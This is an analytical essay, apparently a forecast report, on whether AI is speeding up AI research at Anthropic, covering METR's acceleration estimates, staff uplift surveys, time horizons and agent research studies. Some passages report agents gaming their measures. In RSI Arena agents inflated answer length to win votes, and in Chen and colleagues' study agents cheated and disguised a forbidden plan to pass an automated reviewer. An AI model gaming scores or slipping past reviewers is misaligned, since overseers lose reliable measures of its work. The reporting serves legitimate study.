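METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the most important uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

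METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out particular models. According to 80,000 Hours, almost every version still gave a rate about twice the old one. So no single unusual model or test explains the result, though it does depend on how the scale is built.

Another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for such a jump, the rest of the progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

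Some of the evidence from the spring favours Ord. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the first Mythos model, asked whether its jump was the start of a faster trend. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, was still on the old trend line. The later models count against Ord. After a one-off jump, progress should return to the old rate, but Brinsa notes that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. However, these models cover only a few months, which is a short time for distinguishing a faster rate of progress from a single jump followed by the old rate.

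METR based its wider judgement, including its range of 1.3 to 3, on more than this index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the 19 months before the acceleration began in October 2025. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord by pointing out that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair answer, but it leaves other people little evidence to examine.

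### Why METR credits AI

METR had expected no large acceleration, because improvements become harder to find over time and progress depends heavily on adding computing power (from its summary, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Speeding up the whole process would probably require a remarkable increase in something else.

Growth in Anthropic's computing power could explain the acceleration only if that growth had itself sped up, because steady growth had already contributed to the rate of progress before October 2025. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of the process, and says it is confident that faster growth was not the cause. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company whose computing power grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one training run.

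The remaining possible causes are staff, data, new research ideas and AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR thought a burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. It concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

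The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI having caused it. Researchers said they had once skipped some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. One said promising directions had come from being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

These accounts describe a believable way for AI to speed up research, but they don't measure its effect. METR's figure of 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. An argument by elimination can also leave out a possible explanation. For example, Anthropic's progress could have looked much the same if it had found several good ideas in a row for reasons unconnected with AI.

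Researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make major contributions to model training by itself, but so far it had helped mainly by assisting people. The second point is the most relevant to the forecast because it describes faster progress with people still involved.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI alone made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. It starts from a total of 1.9 times as fast and attributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to AI. That leaves 0.18, so other causes alone would have made the company about 1.2 times as fast. These results would be quite different with other estimates of the total and of AI's share.

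| Total acceleration | Share due to AI | AI alone | Other causes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 1.18 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.60 | 1.40 |

The split assumes that the contributions are additive. They may multiply instead, since a new employee contributes more if every employee has a capable assistant. Multiplying 1.72 by 1.18 gives 2.03, which is more than the measured 1.9. Dividing 1.9 into two factors in the same 80:20 proportion gives 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67 for AI and 1.9^0.2 ≈ 1.14 for everything else. The changes from 1.72 and 1.18 are small compared with the uncertainty in the 80%.

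The two figures also cover different dates, which is a more serious problem. The 1.9 is for the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% is for October 2026 alone. If other causes mattered more at the start, AI's average share over the period was below 80%. The calculation also treats the old rate as progress without AI, but Anthropic's staff already had coding assistants in 2025. Compared with a laboratory that used no AI, AI's contribution would therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

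Even so, AI makes a noticeable difference in every row. A factor of 1.24 would be enough to satisfy the speed-up reading of the forecast. Anthropic would fail that test if almost none of the acceleration in the scores was real, or if METR had badly misjudged its cause. Both are possible but look unlikely.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic's reasons were the ones McCandlish gave: commercial secrecy and the risk of helping other developers go faster.

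Outsiders can therefore examine the published benchmark analysis, but they can't follow most of the reasoning behind the 80%. They also can't see METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks or its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, but publication would have let other specialists try. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the United States Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let some people outside the company see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

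The redactions don't seem to have hidden a conclusion that Anthropic disliked. METR was free to state its main findings, including an awkward one about the company's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR said publicly that the published report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

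### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing signs of acceleration for some weeks. According to thezvi, its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that METR's own figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

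The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not prove that the acceleration was growing from month to month, because the first was a minimum and the later ones drew on additional models. The 1.97 that METR calculated from the private August report, using one of Anthropic's leading indicators, is higher than all three, although it predates them. The four figures support one another less than independent estimates would, because they all come from the same company's data and partly from the same models.

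AECI scores may understate how useful a model is for building its successors. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, roughly a month's progress, but improved a lot on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant only for internal use.

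METR acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real effects. In mathematics, for example, models' scores haven't accelerated much, yet AI has begun to help solve famous open problems.

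Research that is hard to specify remains the largest gap. Naam analyzed real tasks at OpenAI and Google and found much slower improvement than benchmarks suggest. The analysis used little Anthropic data because the company had not published similarly detailed figures, so it can't settle what happened there.

### Why Epoch AI's index shows no similar break

Epoch AI's index of public models shows an earlier acceleration, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted different curves to past results and tested which best predicted data that had been held back. It found that three of four measures, including the index, had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Since then the best public score has risen steadily, by about 15 points a year in Epoch AI's data to December 2025 and about 14 in its data to September 2026. Those rates show no sign of a doubling like the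 one METR found.

The two results are compatible because the indices track different models. Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic's models with its earlier ones. A company that starts behind its rivals improves faster than the frontier while it catches up, even if the frontier keeps moving at the same speed.

METR tested this by including models from all developers, and its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated how good its models were, or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from those earlier results being too low. That would weaken the case considerably, though an estimate of 1.4 would still mean that progress had sped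 up.

More of the difference comes from the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that without them, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Epoch AI had no access to these models, so it could not include them. Catching up also becomes a less convincing explanation once Anthropic's internal models are ahead of every public model, although OpenAI and Google presumably have unreleased models too.

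The two indices may also disagree because they contain different kinds of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If AI has recently improved faster at coding than at mathematics, Anthropic's index would accelerate more. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents matter more for the loop.

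Karthik Tadepalli, an economist outside METR, tried to test METR's result with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. Although his check could not cover the unreleased models, it makes a simple error in METR's analysis less likely.

### Staff estimates and METR's trials

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than the index shows. In April 2026 they estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of about 4. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

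The figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person may not be an equal gain for the company. If Anthropic's progress had sped up in proportion to these answers, it would be twelve times as fast, four times METR's high figure.

METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of staff surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its view, the survey's sample was too small, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

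METR had more than the public report when it made these criticisms. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a private supplement from Anthropic, which included an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. The objections to the survey apply whether employees report a small effect or a large one, so the larger numbers in October did not make survey evidence any better.

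METR's distrust of such answers goes back partly to its own experiment. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They mostly worked with the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract, which gives these results:

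| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |

The trial is weak evidence of what AI can do now, because the models it used are far out of date. It is still useful evidence about self-reports, because even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developers' estimate implied 80. They therefore overrated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5.

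If Anthropic's staff had overestimated their uplift by the same factor in October, the true figure would have been 12/1.5 = 8, which would leave most of the gap between 12 and 2 unexplained. The rest must come from even greater exaggeration, work of little value, or parts of research that a faster employee can't speed up.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on developers, from the follow-up that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low. Developers outside Anthropic in early 2026 also had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's current uplift from the trial, but it does show that even a randomised experiment becomes harder to run once people don't want to work without AI.

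### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code can at least be counted without relying on anyone's impression. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much uplift the increase would imply (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and applied standard economic models of how different kinds of work combine. In every model, researchers' uplift from coding agents alone was above 2. He presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no second person had.

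A common formula shows the general idea, though Kwa's own models may differ from it. Suppose research output is

code^a × other work^(1 − a),

where a is the importance of coding. If a is 0.4 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3. More code produces more research, but by less each time, because someone still has to decide what to test and make sense of the results.

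The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. If a were only 0.2, the same increase in code would give an uplift of about 1.5. If a stayed at 0.4 but half the new code were unnecessary, useful code would have increased fourfold and the uplift would be about 1.7. Models tend to write more code than a person would for the same job, and Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had only recently become as good as their own. An uplift above 2 is therefore plausible but hard to defend as a minimum.

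Kwa's estimate is also an uplift, while METR's 1.9 is an acceleration. Anthropic would probably need an uplift well above 2 to double its progress through AI alone. Kwa's result is compatible with that but can't confirm it. Anthropic could make the code count more informative by publishing how much of the new code its engineers later deleted or rewrote, and how much went into experiments that changed a model's training.

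## Whether models can do research or only carry out instructions

Agents can now do almost all the engineering in an AI research project. When people supply a problem and a way to score answers, agents can also find better methods than experienced researchers propose. They do much worse when they have to work out what a good answer would look like. On the whole-project reading, whether the forecast holds depends on how fast agents improve at this and how much judgement the supervisor is allowed to contribute.

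### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of what an agent can do alone is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent has a given chance of success. Length here means the time a human expert would need, so an agent might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it ran each model about eight times on each task and had people do the tasks to find out how long they took. It then fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write such a curve is

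chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an invented b of 1, the curve gives these results:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
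| 99% | 7 minutes |

The 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon as the better guide to how much work a person can hand over without checking the result.

The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown very quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. That is a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every three months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic gives for the recent trend as a whole. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months but warns that this could be an artefact of the tasks METR measures. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks for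 *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the individual estimates mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. Even shorter horizons are uncertain. Metavert lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. The horizons are therefore good evidence that agents have gone from minutes to many hours of well-defined software work, but they don't reliably measure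 what the best models can do now.

### Making training code faster

The Anthropic test that Jack Clark cited, in which Claude speeds up the training of a small model, is closer to AI research. Claude rewrites the training code, runs it, times it and tries again, and each version must pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic repeats the test with every model it releases. The speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview.

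Anthropic calls this superhuman, but its human baseline, a fourfold speedup, shows only what a skilled researcher can do in about a working day, not how far a team could get in a month.

The size of a speedup also depends on how much waste the original program contains. Google's engineers had presumably tuned Gemini's training code already, and AlphaEvolve cut its training time by 1%. So although the 52-fold speedup is strong evidence that Claude can carry out a long series of experiments towards a fixed goal, it is weak evidence of how much Claude could speed up Anthropic's own training runs.

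### Turning a base model into an assistant

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much larger job. Ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, which had been pretrained but could not yet act as an assistant or even stop at the end of an answer. Each agent had six days to train the best assistant it could, with 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version, while people ran the shared cluster of 64 chips.

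Huang and colleagues compared the results with NVIDIA's own assistant, which the company had made from the same base model. For each benchmark they calculated

progress = (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − base model).

If the base model scored 20, NVIDIA's assistant 70 and the agent's model 58, progress would be 38/50, or 76%. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, made median progress of 76% over 12 benchmarks, while the weakest agent reached 32%. People also compared answers from pairs of models without knowing which model wrote which. The table gives five of the results, with the human ratings adjusted for answer length and formatting.

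| Trained by | GPU-hours used | Median progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA | – | 100% | 1,094 |

Astra's model matched NVIDIA's only after that adjustment. Without the adjustment, voters preferred NVIDIA's assistant, even though it was weakened by having its reasoning switched off.

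All ten agents produced a working assistant, a considerable feat of engineering. One of them gave up on a standard training program after seven hours of memory errors and wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast. But the agents followed similar, well-known methods. All of them trained their assistants on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then used public data about which answers people prefer for further training.

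The agents also made poor decisions about when to stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours with 981 GPU-hours left, because its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test the agent had written. Another agent could not submit its best version because it had cancelled the job that produced that version.

In a second stage, each agent received people's votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, but median progress on the benchmarks rose by only two points. One agent concluded that answer length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. Another agent, whose instructions hadn't mentioned safety, produced a model that was much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on one test rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Agents that pursue a stated measure this literally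 need someone to notice what the measure leaves out.

Huang and colleagues ran each agent once, on one base model, so their experiment shows that agents can do this job but not how reliably they do it. The agents also trained a smaller, separate model that did not replace the models powering them. If a laboratory had agents use the same skills to train its next research assistant, AI would be helping to improve its successor.

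### Anthropic's research agents

Anthropic has come closer to that. In April 2026 it published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings closed 97%.

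The agents worked for 800 hours in total, around ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Still, 97% is a remarkable result on the problem as set, and the agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and making things up. For each, people chose several benchmarks and combined them into one score, a geometric mean that falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model,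 tested each in about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results with one another. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The best-scoring method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers each submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat for three of the behaviours, where no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities.

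In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a researcher's initial idea seems to add little on problems like these once the agents have read the literature and can test their own ideas quickly.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might raise its score. In a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer.

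They also ran a small version of the loop this forecast is about. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was working towards this particular audit, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more. But the experiment shows that one Claude model usefully improved another at the frontier, with people supplying the goal and the test.

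### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues don't count the weak-to-strong experiment as open-ended, because the agents had a number to improve. For their own test, they took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model calls, plus chips for experiments, to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

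They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

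The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. In the personality project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent dropped each idea after small tests, then argued that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had more than half their budget for model calls left at the end.

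This result is worth comparing with that of Chen and colleagues because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. The model found better methods than experienced researchers did in one study and wrote a paper that experts rejected outright in the other. The studies differ in several ways, including the number of agents and the software around them, but the most important difference is probably that only one provided a score. An agent can use a score to see that one approach has stalled and another works better. Without one, it has to judge for itself whether a weak result means the idea is wrong, the experiment was too small or the question needs a new approach.

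Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers might have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A software fault also forced the agents to restart 19 times across the two runs, and they lost some of their accumulated context each time. But the team thought the run with only five restarts produced no better a paper, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. Sol used real data where Opus had relied mostly on artificial examples, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

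Both models are now behind the frontier, so the study provides little evidence about the best agents of late 2026. It also used a standard that much laboratory research doesn't have to meet, because a change to a training method is valuable if it works, even if it would make a dull paper.

### What TasteVal measures

Research judgement includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two separately from coding skill. The model being tested proposes and interprets experiments, while Claude Opus 4.8 does all the coding. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one chip. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance.

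They recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks, with the same agent writing the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Two measures compare a model with that baseline:

- The compute multiplier measures efficiency. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.
- The performance multiplier measures the final result, however much of the budget it took. A simple starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's result as 1.

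The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

### Why the two trends differ

The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier takes 14.6 months to double. The two trends are compatible because further progress on a problem gets harder. An expert may make most of their gains in the first ten hours and spend the other thirty on small improvements. A model that does slightly better can then match the expert's final result in far less time.

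Suppose that the score grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 0.2, a figure chosen here to fit the two trends. Doubling a model's efficiency has the same effect as doubling its computing power, so it multiplies the score by

2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

Doubling the score requires five doublings of efficiency. At three months each, they take 15 months, close to the measured 14.6.

This may also explain part of the sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier. Before December 2025, it doubled every 14 months, about as slowly as performance. Weaker models may have been on the steep early part of the curve, where a better result saves little computing. As models approached the experts' level, they reached the flat part, where a slightly better result saves many hours. Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration in the performance multiplier.

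The efficiency trend can't last through the forecast period on these tasks. In the 32 months from October 2026 to June 2029, doubling every three months would multiply efficiency by about 1,600. A model that only matched the expert at the start would then need about a minute and a half of computing to match what the expert achieves with 40 hours, and that is hardly enough for one experiment. The slower performance trend would multiply performance by about 4.6 over the same period. Efficiency matters most when a laboratory knows what it wants and is short of computing power. The performance trend is a better guide to whether models will find results that experts don't reach.

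TasteVal's tasks are also better defined than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is consistent with what happened to the agents that had no score in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

Claude Fable 5.1 was also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

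None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Most combined known methods. The finding shows that 40 hours of computing on a well-defined task rarely calls for invention, not that people would have invented something where the models didn't.

Models are improving more slowly at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score won't change and the best possible accuracy. If that trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, more than a year after the forecast period ends.

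### Choosing what to investigate

TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the first part of research judgement, which is choosing one. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments of their own. Each model predicted the outcomes of its proposed experiments and ranked them, and other agents then attempted every experiment. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

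So models can supply plenty of worthwhile experiments. They are less good at picking the best one, a skill that a laboratory needs if its agents propose far more experiments than it can run. A model's first choice matched the AI judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. AI judges are an imperfect standard, especially for what is worth pursuing.

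Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a similar skill. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, a model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one participant pointed out that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. Nobody ran the experiments, so the researchers' preferences could be wrong.

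Anthropic is more optimistic, based on its own research sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, and showed various models only what had happened up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each model's proposed next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and, five months later, Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise is the more useful result, though with 129 cases each percentage could be off by eight or nine points.

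Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. There is real evidence of improvement, but research judgement is harder to train than the ability to explain jokes. A person can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, so developers can collect many examples of good and bad answers. A laboratory may wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction, and it rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen another. However, Jaffe and Sherburn think the laboratories may not yet be training models directly to design experiments, in which case progress could speed up once they do.

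A lot depends on whether models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at designing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They had to assume that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve at the same rate as those it does.

### What a supervised researcher would still need

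Divided by Epoch AI's six phases, the work looks like this in late 2026:

| Phase | What agents can do | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Rank proposals, without clear skill | The question, the budget and the decision to give up |
| Design | Propose sound experiments and combine known methods | A new approach when the first ideas fail |
| Build | Nearly all of it | Access and occasional repairs |
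| Run | Nearly all of it | Limits, and reminders to use the time available |
| Analyse | Compare results when there is a score | A judgement of whether a result is real and important |
| Communicate | Write complete reports | Checks for omissions, and often a clearer draft |

In practice, the division between doing research and carrying out instructions is less clear. OpenAI's staff still step in during more than half of their agents' longer successful tasks, including tasks that are mostly building and running. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of four frontier laboratories, none of which appeared to leave its research agenda or budget to agents.

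A supervised AI researcher nearly exists already for problems where success can be scored well. Chen and colleagues chose the behaviours and the benchmarks, and their agents did the rest, from reading the literature to finding a method that worked. The evaluations behind Astra's High rating for self-improvement also use problems of this kind. By 2029, such agents will probably be able to handle larger ones. Much of AI development consists of these problems, because a laboratory can often measure whether a model has become cheaper, faster or more accurate.

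The rejected papers came from a stricter test of open-ended research than the forecast requires. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents almost no guidance during the work, while the whole-project reading allows a supervisor. A researcher who checked in once a day could easily have corrected some of the failures by telling the agent to test its other two ideas properly, use real data and spend the rest of its money. With that help, today's agents might have produced a better paper, though nobody knows whether it would have been good enough to be accepted.

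It is a more serious failure if every early idea fails and the supervisor has to think of the one that works, because the supervisor has then done the essential part of the research. The agent would be an excellent assistant, which satisfies the useful-work reading but not the whole-project one. To meet the whole-project reading by mid-2029, agents need to recognise without a score that an approach has failed, and then find a better one. They don't need to choose the laboratory's goals or invent the next Transformer.

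## What could hold progress back

Slow steps in the research process, diminishing returns, a shortage of chips and deliberate restraint could all hold back AI research before mid-2029. The main risk is that AI speeds up research less and that agents able to complete a whole project arrive later. Researchers would still have the everyday help they already get from AI.

### Work that AI does not speed up

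In the earlier example, coding ten times as fast made the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast. To do much better, AI has to speed up other phases too. The table shows a project that would take 100 days without AI, with an invented split: 40 days for Build, 25 for Run, 15 for Analyse, 10 for Design, and 5 each for Decide and Communicate.

| Phases that AI makes ten times as fast | Days left | Speed of the project | Speed if those phases took no time |
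|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 64 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Build, Run | 41.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Build, Run, Communicate | 37 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| The same and Analyse | 23.5 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| The same and Design | 14.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| All six | 10 | 10 | No limit |

A laboratory could automate most of its tasks with a modest effect on its pace, then see a large effect from automating the last few. Deciding takes 5 of the original 100 days. Once AI has sped up everything else, the work takes 14.5 days, and deciding still takes 5 of them. Speeding up deciding as well raises the pace from 6.9 to 10 times the original.

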